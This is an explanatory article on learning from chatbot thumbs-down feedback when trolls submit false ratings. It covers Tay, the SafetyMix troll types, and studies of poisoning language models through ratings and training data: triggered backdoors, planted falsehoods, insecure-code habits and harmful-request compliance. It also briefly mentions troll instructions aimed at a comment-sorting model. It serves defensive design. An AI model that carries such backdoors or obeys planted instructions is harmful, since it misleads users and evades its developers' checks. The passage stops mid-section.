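# Learning from users' thumbs-down feedback when some users are trolls

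## Thumbs-down signals and how they reach a model

Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons under each response, which users click to show whether they liked it. Some products then ask for a reason. Developers count the clicks to see how a product is doing, and several have also used them to retrain the chatbot so that its next version gives fewer responses of the kind people disliked. A flag is a thumbs-down click on one response, with or without a stated reason. Flags are one kind of organic feedback, which comes from ordinary users of a deployed system rather than from paid annotators. Organic feedback can be unreliable because anyone can give it, including people who misread the response and people who would enjoy making the chatbot worse.

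The chatbot is a language model, a program that takes in text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and writes by picking one token after another. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text. They then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples or scores, to shift its probabilities toward the responses they want. Developers use flags in this second stage. In the systems that companies have described in detail, the model does not change at the moment a user clicks thumbs-down.

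### From one click to the next version

Suppose a user asks when a certain bridge opened, the chatbot gives the date of a different bridge, and the user clicks the thumbs-down. What the user sees next depends on the product. The best-documented example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022 as a public research release. Meta later published conversations and feedback from users who had agreed to share them, so outsiders can study the clicks. According to *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, and other. The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better.

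When a user gives a thumbs-down, the developer has to store the conversation up to that point as well as the response, because whether an answer is right depends on the question. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes records used at Meta, in which each example consists of up to ten turns of history, the latest prompt, the response, and a yes-or-no label for the user's reaction. It also helps to store any reason the user gave and an identifier for the user, since without the identifier the developer can't tell that one person has flagged a hundred good responses.

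The next step is to clean the data. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team first removes material that fails privacy and safety checks, then thins out nearly identical prompts, and finally adjusts the mix, for instance by capping any one character at 3% of the conversations. None of these steps checks whether the user's verdict was right. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) did check this in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, by dropping the feedback of users whose clicks disagreed too often with a trained model's predictions.

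The surviving records can change the chatbot directly or indirectly. On the indirect route, the developer first trains a reward model, a second model that takes a conversation and a response and outputs a score predicting how good the response is. Training adjusts it to give low scores to responses like the ones users flagged and high scores to responses like the ones they liked. The developer then uses the scores to train the chatbot. In rejection sampling, the chatbot writes several candidate responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the chatbot on the best candidate if its score clears a threshold. In reinforcement learning, each training step makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The wrong bridge date need not appear when the chatbot is trained, because it affects the chatbot through the scores. A reward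 model can also score responses that nobody rated, and Xu and colleagues used theirs to label the chatbot's responses in the logged conversations.

In the direct route, the developer trains the chatbot on the labelled responses without a reward model, raising the probability of liked responses and lowering that of flagged ones. One such method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs only a good or bad label for each response.

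Either route can push the chatbot too far, so developers commonly tie it to a reference model, the frozen copy of the chatbot from which training starts. In reinforcement learning, the quantity that training tries to raise is, on average over many conversations,

r(x, y) − β · KL(new model ‖ reference model)

Here x is the conversation, y the response and r the reward model's score. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. When β is zero, the chatbot is trained only to maximize the reward, and when β is very large, it barely changes. Nie and colleagues use a variant in which the reference is a running average of earlier checkpoints (saved copies of the model), so the reference also shifts gradually during training.

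A retrained chatbot is still only a candidate for release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an overly flattering GPT-4o update, describes the checks that ChatGPT candidates went through at the time: automated tests, hands-on sessions with expert staff, safety evaluations, and then an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares the results. The A/B test uses thumbs clicks again, this time to measure the candidate. If the developer also trained on thumbs, the test will miss the same problems that the thumbs missed in training.

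After release, the new version draws new clicks and the cycle starts again. Nie and colleagues repeated the cycle for 15 versions. They have some evidence that newer data works better. Starting from the same checkpoint, they trained one model on prompts from the latest version's traffic and another on prompts from earlier versions. In an A/B test, the first scored 10.6% higher on their measure of how deeply users engaged. That experiment varied the prompts, not the clicks, but old thumbs-down clicks have a similar weakness because they record the failings of a version that has since been replaced.

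### A single label and a paired preference

Much of the research on training chatbots from human judgement uses paired preferences, in which an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A thumbs click instead labels a single response. Both kinds of data can train a reward model, but they constrain it differently.

With single labels, the developer treats σ(r(x, y)) as the probability that a user will call the response good, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any score to a value between 0 and 1. With pairs, the probability that the annotator prefers the first response to the second is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), so only the difference between the scores matters. If two responses have scores of 2 and 0, the pair formula gives the higher-scoring one an 88% chance of being preferred. If both scores rise by 3, as might happen in a kind of conversation where users give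 thumbs-up more freely, the pair formula still gives 88%, but the single-label formula raises the weaker response's chance of being called good from 50% to 95%.

Comparing two responses to the same conversation cancels out the effect of the conversation and leaves the difference between the responses. A single label reflects both the conversation and the response. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative clicks differed widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model can therefore predict clicks well from the kind of conversation alone.

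A thumbs-down on the bridge date also marks it as bad without showing what a better answer would have been, though a stated reason narrows the possibilities a little. Developers accept this because an ordinary chat shows one response at a time. Comparing responses in pairs requires a second response and somebody willing to read both.

### Why developers want the clicks anyway

The main attraction is that the data come from real use. Paid annotators follow researchers' guidelines, often on topics the researchers chose, and Han and colleagues argue that the annotators' judgements may not match the priorities of the product's users. Xu and colleagues found a sharp difference between older datasets and real use when they tested the safety classifier, a separate model that had screened BlenderBot 3's messages. Its F1 score, a measure out of 100 that balances missed unsafe messages against false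 alarms, was between 80 and 94 on four older public datasets but 51 on conversations from the deployment. After they retrained it with labelled deployment conversations, it scored 98. The gap somewhat overstates the advantage of real-use data, because the old classifier had already blocked what it could recognise, leaving the logs with the cases it had missed. Real users supplied the conversations that the older datasets lacked, but crowdworkers supplied the labels.

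Clicks are also cheap, because annotators must be paid for every label while a popular product's users click for free. The clicks seem to reflect something that matters to users. Han and colleagues found that new users of Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose chatbot, had 7% lower odds of still being active in the second week when their first-day thumbs-down ratio was ten percentage points higher. This is only a modest correlation, but it is in the expected direction.

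Feedback clicks have three defects, and the first is that they are sparse. In Han and colleagues' data, only about one message in a thousand received a "Love" reaction, a heart that users could attach to a response. Even in BlenderBot 3, which had visible thumbs, users flagged only about 2% of the bot's messages. Sparseness would matter less if a missing click had a clear meaning. Han and colleagues had to label every message without a heart as a zero, whether users hated it, found it adequate, or never finished reading it.

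The clicks also contain label noise, meaning that some don't match the truth, whether because of a slip of the finger, a misunderstanding, irritation left over from an earlier turn, or some other cause. Careful annotators produce noisy labels too. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each of a set of response pairs, then trained reward models on the results. When tested against one randomly chosen annotator's label, a model trained on the unanimous pairs and an untrained model were both right about 59% of the time. When tested on the pairs where all three annotators agreed, the trained model was right 70.9% of the time and the untrained model 66.8%. A model trained on the random single labels did just as well on those agreed pairs. Scattered errors therefore did little harm to the training, but they hid the improvement when noisy labels were used as the test.

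Errors in the same direction are worse than random ones, because more data will not average them out. Nie and colleagues observed that users often give no thumbs-up to a sensible clarifying question and give it to the final answer instead. A model trained to predict thumbs then favours long answers over questions, however many clicks it trains on. Han and colleagues noticed a related bias against refusals, which users seldom reward even when refusing is right. Nie and colleagues tried to predict five user signals, including the thumbs-down, but ended up using only the thumbs-up and whether the user carried on chatting.

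Finally, some clicks are adversarial. A helper gives feedback in good faith, and most of it is correct. A troll gives false feedback or abusive input on purpose. Shuster and colleagues use the word "troll" more loosely, to include unengaged users. Unlike careless users, trolls can choose which errors to make and coordinate them with other trolls.

### Tay

Microsoft's Tay, the best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot, did not involve thumbs ratings. Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot with the slang and manner of a teenage girl, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), engineers had trained it on anonymised public data and material from professional comedians, and planned for it to learn more language patterns from the people it talked to. The day after the release,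 Fortune (2016) quoted Microsoft's pitch that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets."

A few hours after the launch, somebody on 4chan, a message board with a reputation for trolling, posted a link to Tay's account and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Many of them used a "repeat after me" function that made Tay post whatever they typed, which required no learning. Tay also posted offensive tweets without that command. When one user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum takes replies like this as a sign that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language. That is plausible, but Microsoft released few details of how Tay learned, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the output came from learning and how much from echoing.

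Microsoft suspended Tay's account about 16 hours after launch, by which time the bot had tweeted more than 95,000 times. A spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", as Spokane Public Radio (2016) reported. On 25 March Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) and attributed the failure to a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability in the bot. Critics thought this understated the designers' responsibility. Tay had canned answers for a few sensitive subjects, such as the police killing of Eric Garner, but apparently no block on words like "Hitler" or "genocide". The game developer Zoë Quinn, a frequent target of online abuse, argued that anyone releasing a bot that learned from Twitter should have planned for abuse.

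Lee's post also drew a contrast with Xiaoice, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China that some 40 million people were using, happily by his account. Peter Bright of Ars Technica, quoted in a Santa Clara University comparison of the two bots, pointed out that Xiaoice operated in a very different environment. The comparison is loose, since the bots also differed in language and platform, and nobody outside Microsoft could check how similar the software was. Still, it gives a reason not to read too much into a quiet deployment, because years of friendly conversation with Xiaoice's users had not prepared Microsoft for a few hours with a different population.

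Trolls corrupted Tay through the messages they wrote to it, so the case is not evidence that false ratings can ruin a model. Messages to a bot that learns from conversation supply words it may later produce, whereas a rating can only reward or punish what the chatbot has already written. Tay does show how quickly an organised group can find a way to change a chatbot's behaviour, and how little time a developer has to react when user input affects the chatbot without any check. Shuster and colleagues, who cite Tay as their example of adversarial users, planned to retrain BlenderBot 3 in large successive batches rather than live, which leaves time to inspect the feedback and discard some of it before each update.

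## What trolls can do with a feedback button

Tay's trolls could only type messages. Users of a chatbot with feedback buttons can also rate its answers, and abusive messages and false ratings don't always come from the same users. A user who swears at the chatbot may still rate its answers accurately, while a polite user may give every correct answer a thumbs-down.

### Abusive messages and false ratings

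In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers judge messages that members of the public had typed to BlenderBot 3. The workers rated 31% of the messages as poor, and 42% of those (about 13% of the total) as rude or inappropriate. Nobody in that exercise checked how accurately the rude users rated the bot. A developer who discarded every rude user's ratings would lose some honest feedback and keep the ratings of trolls who write politely.

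A sincere rating can also teach a model the wrong thing. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied written reactions such as "Great job!" in two public collections of chatbot conversations. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than a random sample, and the researchers found on reading them that users tended to praise the model for going along with inappropriate requests. In one collection, many of the praised exchanges were jailbreaks, in which the user tries to talk a model out of its safety rules. These users may have sincerely liked the responses, but a developer who trained on their praise would be rewarding the chatbot for complying with such requests. The "true" label therefore has to mean what the developer wants more of, which may differ from what the user liked.

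### Seven kinds of user

Ju and colleagues built a benchmark called SafetyMix to study false labels under controlled conditions. Its simulated users supply pieces of text and mark each one safe or unsafe. Marking text unsafe is like giving a thumbs-down, except that chatbot users rate text the model wrote.

Each type of user has a 2×2 matrix of probabilities. The columns are for text that is truly safe (left) or truly unsafe (right), and the rows give the chance that the user marks it safe (top) or unsafe (bottom). The bottom-left number is the rate of false flags, and the top-right number is how often the user approves unsafe text. Ju and colleagues write out the matrices for a helper and for a troll who reverses every label. The other matrices below follow from their definitions and the 80% rate in their main experiments. A semicolon separates the top row from the bottom row.

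| User type | Text supplied | Matrix | Classifier error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | Ordinary, safe and unsafe | [1, 0; 0, 1] | 4% |
| Troll | Ordinary, safe and unsafe | [0.2, 0.8; 0.8, 0.2] | 31% |
| Master troll | Subtle, safe and unsafe | [0.2, 0.8; 0.8, 0.2] | 29% |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary, safe and unsafe | [0.6, 0.4; 0.4, 0.6] | 16% |
| Safe troll | Ordinary and subtle, safe and unsafe | [1, 1; 0, 0] | 21% |
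| Unsafe troll | Ordinary and subtle, safe and unsafe | [0, 0; 1, 1] | 22% |
| Gaslight troll | Subtle, unsafe only | [–, 1; –, 0] | 21% |

"Subtle" text is text that crowdworkers wrote to be hard for a classifier, such as an insult with no swear words. The last column comes from an experiment in which Ju and colleagues trained a small classifier on 200 labelled messages, about ten from each user. Half the users were helpers and half were trolls of one type, except in the first row, where all were helpers. The researchers then tested the classifier on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, weighting safe and unsafe text equally, so guessing would give an error of 50%.

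A model trained only on a helper's labels learns the right distinction. If a troll reversed every label, a model trained on those labels alone would learn the exact opposite, which is useful to a developer who has worked out what the troll is doing. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) reports simulations in which a consistently adversarial rater was more useful than a random one to a system that learned which raters to trust, although extra feedback did not bring the usual improvement once adversarial raters dominated. The standard troll in SafetyMix tells the truth 20% of the time, so a model trained only on this troll's labels would learn the opposite distinction less clearly.

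When helpers and standard trolls are equally numerous, 60% of the labels are right. With enough data a classifier could still find the correct distinction, but with only 200 messages it got 31% wrong. Most of the false labels would fall on safe messages, because only about 10% of the text in the pool that Ju and colleagues drew on was unsafe. In 1,000 such messages, this mixture of users would correctly flag 60 unsafe messages and wrongly flag 360 safe ones, so six out of every seven flags would be false. The same would happen with a chatbot that mostly gives good answers, because trolls would have more good answers to flag. Training on these flags, by either route, would push the chatbot away from good answers.

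The unsafe troll takes this to the extreme by flagging everything. A model trained only on these labels learns that nothing is acceptable. In a real product, the damage would probably be narrower. If these users mostly talked about one subject, a reward model could learn that answers on that subject are bad, and the chatbot might become evasive about it.

The safe troll gives everything a thumbs-up, so a model trained only on those labels never learns that any text is bad. If half of the users do this, only half of the bad text gets flagged. Such a troll is hard to tell from a contented user who clicks thumbs-up out of habit, because both approve good and bad text alike.

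Lazy trolls are careless rather than hostile. They give a random label 80% of the time, and half of those labels are right by luck, so 40% of all their labels are wrong. A model could still slowly learn the right distinction from them. Their matrix is identical to the average matrix of a crowd that is half helpers and half standard trolls, so a developer who saw only the pooled labels, without user identifiers, could not tell the two crowds apart.

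The master troll mislabels as often as the standard troll but supplies subtle text, for which a classifier most needs correct labels. The gaslight troll supplies only subtly unsafe text, so the left column of that matrix is empty, and it always marks this text safe. A model trained on those labels learns to classify veiled abuse as safe, and no helper in SafetyMix supplies a correctly labelled example of such abuse. None of the filters that Ju and colleagues tried did better than ordinary training against this type. The error rates of 29% and 21% probably understate the harm from these two types, since the test messages were all of the ordinary kind.

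### An attacker with a goal

Most of these trolls make a model generally worse. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such untargeted attacks from targeted ones, which aim at a particular wrong output. Many targeted attacks rely on a trigger, a feature of the input such as a rare phrase. The model misbehaves when the trigger is present and seems normal otherwise.

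A troll who wants to teach a chatbot a particular falsehood through a thumbs button can't write the false response, because the chatbot writes the responses. The gaslight troll in SafetyMix doesn't face this obstacle. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether it stops an attack in *LLM Hypnosis*. Their simulated attacker can only choose what to ask and how to rate the reply. It gets the model to produce the false statement, then gives that reply a thumbs-up.

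The researchers mainly used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and checked their results on a second model of similar size. They trained it with KTO on about 2,000 rated responses. The attacker supplied 10% of these, and a public dataset stood in for ordinary users' feedback. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions, each with one false answer and one sound one.

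Before the attack, the model picked the false answer about facts concerning an invented animal 5% of the time. Afterwards it did so 51% or 65% of the time, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed the attack's effect. For false financial news, the rate rose to 81%. In another test, the researchers mixed 100 of the attacker's examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, and the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. The attack accounts for only about 39 percentage points of that, because the model chose the false news 34% of the time without it.

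The model also picks a false statement from two options much more readily than it produces one unprompted. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions about the invented animal or the news, the model mostly went back to its original answers, even after training on 5,000 examples with 40% from the attacker. It took 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, for the false claims to appear in 16% of the answers. In an earlier experiment, the researchers wrote the false training examples themselves instead of only rating the model's output, and the model repeated the falsehoods in 93% of its open answers. Being limited to ratings therefore makes it much harder for an attacker to plant new facts.

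It was less of a handicap with computer code. The attacker rewarded code that skipped a standard security check when connecting to a website. After training on the usual 2,000 examples, the model wrote the insecure version in 60% of its solutions to open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that shifting a model toward something it can already do is easier than overriding what it knows. That seems plausible, and it makes attacks on habits more worrying than attacks on facts. Insecure code is also harder for an ordinary user to notice than a made-up animal.

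The training method seems to matter too. Hillel and colleagues repeated the invented-animal test with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. They call the effect "comparable" to KTO's, but they report 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open ones. It is unclear from their wording whether the 11% is a final rate or an increase, but either way it is far below the 51–65% they found with KTO.

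Another experiment with DPO supports the same conclusion. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the attacker supplied 10% of the preference pairs, including the text of the responses. Both models tested learned to prefer the attacker's response in nearly all the poisoned pairs, but on new prompts one produced the attacker's kind of answer only 30% of the time and the other 7%. This is probably because DPO can widen the gap between two responses without making the preferred one likely. The theoretical analysis in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that under attack DPO stays closer to the reference model than training with a reward model does, especially when the attacker wants a large change. This is some evidence that training directly on single thumbs labels is riskier than training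 on pairs, but it comes from a few small models.

Hillel and colleagues did not test the attack against the cleaning steps that companies use. Thinning out near-identical prompts, as Nie and colleagues do, might remove some of the attacker's examples, and a limit on ratings per account would force the attacker to use more accounts. They also did not try attacking indirectly through a reward model.

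### Whether an honest majority dilutes the attack

Popular products have far more honest users than trolls, but this may not protect them, even as they grow. The harm from false ratings doesn't depend simply on their share of the total, so an attacker with 100 of them could still do damage when there are a million ratings instead of 1,000.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs can stay about the same as models and their training data grow. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed at every model size with 100 such documents but worked at every size with 250, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much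 clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, which is closer to learning from feedback. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. In a similar test, they taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the whole set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

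Clean examples don't dilute the poison here because hardly any of them contradict it. An ordinary question with an ordinary answer doesn't show the model what to do when the trigger appears. Hillel and colleagues give a similar explanation for their result with 10,000 ordinary ratings: the false ratings all push the model in one direction, and most of the honest ones are about something else.

There is evidence on the other side. In Nika and colleagues' analysis, the number of false preferences an attacker needs depends on how much feedback the developer already has and how far it conflicts with the attacker's aim. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that when poison made up 0.01% or less of the training data, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the later stages of training. Earlier work by Rando and Tramèr is closer to thumbs feedback, because they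 poisoned the preference data used to train a reward model. Their attack, which aimed to make the model comply with any harmful request containing a trigger, failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned. Souly and colleagues' attackers also wrote complete training examples, which users with a thumbs button can't do. The constant count they found is therefore a reason not to rely on dilution, but it doesn't show how many false clicks would be enough.

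Clean data can even help an attacker. Earlier research had shown that a model can pick up traits from another model's output even when the output seems unrelated to them. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of them never answered anyone in German. But when they added 100,000 lists that an ordinary copy had written for other users, the model trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never for the other names they tried.

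Their explanation is that in the poisoned lists the name and the task always occur together, so training can link the German to either one. It mostly links it to the task of continuing lists, which has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without the German trait, which leaves the name as the thing that predicts it. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple model:

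L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

L is the fraction of the trait that appears when the trigger is present, n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c is the number of clean ones. q runs from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poison, to 1, for clean data that match it except for the trigger. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the values the researchers chose for illustration (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of 3%. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding any amount of unrelated data leaves it at 3%. With only 100 poisoned examples, L is around 6% even with the 100,000 matching clean examples.

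The experiments broadly match the formula. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean lists with general instructions, the model no longer used German. With 100,000 clean lists, it needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn to use it. They found the same effect with bird names. After training on 600 examples in which Michael received obsolete names for American birds, the model sounded like somebody from the 19th century in about 8% of its replies to Michael. When they added 20,000 examples with current bird names for other users, that share rose to 72%.

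Clarke and colleagues trained small models on complete responses, so applying their result to thumbs ratings takes some guesswork. Suppose a group of trolls flags good answers about tax, but only when they mention a certain politician. Honest ratings of other tax answers could help a reward model single out the politician's name as the thing that makes an answer bad. The protection against this comes from honest ratings of answers that do mention the politician, and there may be few of them. If ratings were as rare as the hearts in Han and colleagues' data, a subject that came up in 10,000 messages would get about ten honest ratings. A hundred false ones would outnumber them ten to one, however many people used the chatbot for other things.

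Souly and colleagues found that a small amount of relevant data can undo much of the damage. They took GPT-3.5-turbo models that had learned to switch to German and trained them further on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the trigger's success rate to below 30%. They could choose such effective examples because they knew which behaviour the attack had planted, but a developer looking at thumbs feedback usually wouldn't know that.

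## Collecting feedback that can be checked later

Developers rarely know at the time which clicks are false. They can check a click later only if they stored enough information with it. Before any training starts, they have to decide what to store, what to ask users, when to ask, and which users to ask.

### What to store with each click

| Stored item | What the developer can do with it |
|---|---|
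| Pseudonymous user identifier | Group one person's clicks and judge them together |
| The response and everything the model saw before writing it | Ask somebody else to judge the same response |
| Model and interface version | Separate a change in the model from a change in the buttons |
| Times of the response and the click | Find sudden bursts of flags, and tell quick reactions from later verdicts |
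| Reason, comment or correction | See what the user objected to |
| Whether the user volunteered the rating or answered a request | Estimate how unusual the volunteers are |

The stored context has to include more than the visible chat. BlenderBot 3 could search the internet and keep notes about the user, and Shuster and colleagues let users click on a message to see the search query, the chosen document and the notes. If the bot gives the wrong date for a bridge, a reviewer needs that document to tell whether the model misread it or repeated an error in it.

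A pseudonymous identifier is a code that stands for an account, and the developer stores the list matching codes to accounts separately. Without such a code, the developer has to judge each click on its own. Suppose a trusted reviewer disagrees with 20% of a helper's clicks and 80% of a troll's, and one user in 100 is a troll. After one disagreement, the chance that the user is a troll is only 4%, because helpers are much more common. If the reviewer disagrees with eight of ten clicks from the same user, the chance rises to 98%. This calculation treats the ten clicks as independent, so it overstates the chance that a helper who keeps repeating one honest mistake is a troll. A developer who catches a troll also needs the identifier to find and remove that troll's earlier clicks.

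If the code changed with every conversation, it would be almost useless for filtering, because users click too rarely. In the BlenderBot 3 data that Xu and colleagues analysed, the average conversation had 12 bot messages, and users clicked a thumb on about 4.5% of bot messages, or roughly once every two conversations. At that rate, ten clicks would take nearly 20 conversations. Only 31% of users clicked at all, so those who did would reach ten sooner.

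A code that groups a person's clicks reduces their privacy because it also links everything they typed, which may identify them even if the record contains no name. Replacing the codes every few months would limit this, but it would also give every troll a clean record.

Meta asked BlenderBot 3's users to agree that it could publish selected conversations, and to leave personal details out of their messages. It also tried to remove such details automatically. A box on the chat page was ticked by default, and users could untick it if they didn't want to share a conversation. An opt-out like this doesn't help trolls much, because a troll who wants to influence training has to leave the box ticked. But it means losing some honest feedback, perhaps from the most sensitive conversations.

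### What to ask the user

A bare thumbs-down on the bridge date shows the developer only that somebody disliked the answer. It takes one tap, so it is easy for helpers to give and for trolls to give in bulk.

A menu of reasons helps show why a user flagged a response, but BlenderBot 3's menu helped less than one would expect from five options. In Xu and colleagues' data, 86% of flags were for "off topic" or "nonsensical or incorrect", and the second of these covers both gibberish and a fluent answer with the wrong date. Some reasons are also more accurate than others. If the developer treats certain reasons as urgent, trolls can exploit that, for instance by marking good political answers as inappropriate to try to get them suppressed quickly.

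In a free-text comment, the user can explain what is wrong with an answer, for example that the date it gives for a bridge belongs to another bridge, and a reviewer can check this. A troll has to invent a plausible fault, and twenty accounts that paste the same complaint are easy to spot. But comments take effort to write and may contain abuse or personal details. If the developer uses a language model to sort the comments, a troll can also write instructions aimed at that model.

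Users who correct an answer give the developer the right information, such as a date, as well as pointing out the error. Corrections are also the riskiest kind of feedback, because they let a stranger write text that the developer may then train the chatbot to produce. In Hillel and colleagues' simulations, planting false facts was much harder for an attacker who could only rate responses, not write them.

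Richer feedback doesn't always produce a better model. Shuster and colleagues report an experiment in which crowdworkers gave several kinds of feedback to chatbots that searched the internet. Training BlenderBot 2 on good-or-bad labels raised its share of good responses from 33.2% to 37.8%, and training it on corrected answers raised the share to 40.3%. For another model, SeeKeR, labels raised the share from 49.3% to 55.5%, but corrected answers raised it only to 52.2%. Free-text comments did slightly worse than labels for both models. The best results, 47.0% for BlenderBot 2 and 59.1% for SeeKeR, came from combining labels with corrections to the particular step that had gone wrong, such as a bad search query. These crowdworkers had little reason to lie, so the experiment doesn't measure how much trolls would spoil each kind of feedback. It seems sensible to make everything beyond the thumbs-up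 or thumbs-down optional, and to have a reviewer check corrections before training on them.

### How people understand the buttons

*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, October 2026) reports a study of feedback tools conducted with eBay. The researchers inspected 40 products with generative AI features, 32 of which collected feedback on those features. Then 24 eBay staff, including designers, engineers and lawyers, each rated three tools from a set of 12 on 11 criteria, such as how easy the buttons were to find. Finally, 13 eBay users tried a clickable prototype while imagining that an AI feature had gone wrong, for instance by giving a biased or inaccurate response.

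The researchers and staff found many faults in the existing tools. Some buttons appeared only when the user hovered over a response or held a finger on it. Menus included phrases like "Being lazy" and "overactive refusal", and some had no option for harmful or biased content. Some tools sent the vote on the first tap, before the user had seen a privacy notice, and many didn't let the user take it back. Some products accepted praise on the web but only complaints on mobile. For those products, the ratio of good to bad clicks would depend on how many people used their phones, which is one reason to store the interface version.

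The prototype had thumbs, a form with eight optional reasons and a text box, and a thank-you message with an "Unsend" link. Participants disagreed about whether the thumbs referred to the latest response or the whole feature, so a developer could easily record a complaint about the feature against a good response. Some participants who imagined a serious harm skipped the thumbs, which they took for a simple vote, and looked for a way to report the problem. Thumbs-down flags may therefore undercount the worst responses unless the developer stores such reports with them. Frik and colleagues recommend accepting only one submission per response, which would also stop a troll from flagging the same response repeatedly from one account.

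One version of the form had a switch that let users withhold their ID. Most participants weren't very concerned about sending it, a few doubted that the switch would work, and some wanted eBay to have the ID so it could contact them. This is mildly encouraging for developers who need identifiers, but people may feel differently about a chatbot they confide in than about shopping features. Only two participants mentioned that the form might send data they hadn't typed, such as their location or purchase history, so developers can't assume that people who click have knowingly agreed to share all the data sent with the click. Trolls would presumably use the switch, so it would be safer to leave unidentified flags out of training.

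eBay funded the study, employed two of its four authors and edited the paper to protect confidential information, though the outside researchers ran the user tests. The study didn't measure whether the prototype led to more accurate flags, or how a troll would use it.

### Publicity and framing

The same interface can attract very different users. Before launching BlenderBot 3, Meta ran a small trial with people recruited through advertisements. Xu and colleagues observed far fewer adversarial conversations in this trial than after press and social media coverage began. The trial users set off the safety classifier less often and talked much less about divisive politics or Meta itself. In the post-launch data, the classifier marked more than 5% of messages as unsafe in about 60,000 of 228,000 conversations.

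Xu and colleagues give no figures for the trial, and advertisements may reach different people from news stories, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to publicity. Still, a developer who tunes a troll filter during a trial with little publicity may find it too lenient in launch week. If the developer stores the time of each click, they can examine that week separately.

Xu and colleagues also think that the setting affects how people behave, and give the example of LIGHT, a fantasy game described in *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2020). Each player acted out a character in conversation with a chatbot playing another. A model gave every line the player wrote up to five stars for how well it fitted the scene, and these scores earned players badges and a place on a leaderboard. More than 13,000 people played. According to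 Xu and colleagues, most players behaved well and wrote good messages.

Nobody compared the same people inside and outside the game, and people who choose a role-playing game may be unusually cooperative. Fiction also changes what counts as offensive, since a thief who threatens to rob another character is only playing the part. Copying the game's scoring for thumbs clicks is risky, because users who earned points whenever a model agreed with their rating would learn to guess the model's opinion instead of giving their own. The published LIGHT data contain nothing about the players except their messages, which protects their privacy but prevents outside researchers from filtering by player.

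Smaller design choices may matter too. Xu and colleagues report that a friendly face on the bot can encourage friendlier conversations. In *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots* (2023), Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues found that an abstract human-like image changed how people perceived a chatbot, and that explaining its responses might affect how often users gave feedback. A redesign could therefore change the number of flags even if the model stayed the same.

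### When to ask

Honest users can also misjudge how much a chatbot has helped them. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Microsoft Research experiment in which 297 people each wrote two workplace briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, 153 randomly chosen participants used a version that made them plan before it wrote a draft. They had to specify things like the purpose and the intended reader, then decide how to break the task down. The other 144 used an ordinary chat assistant, as everybody did for the second brief.

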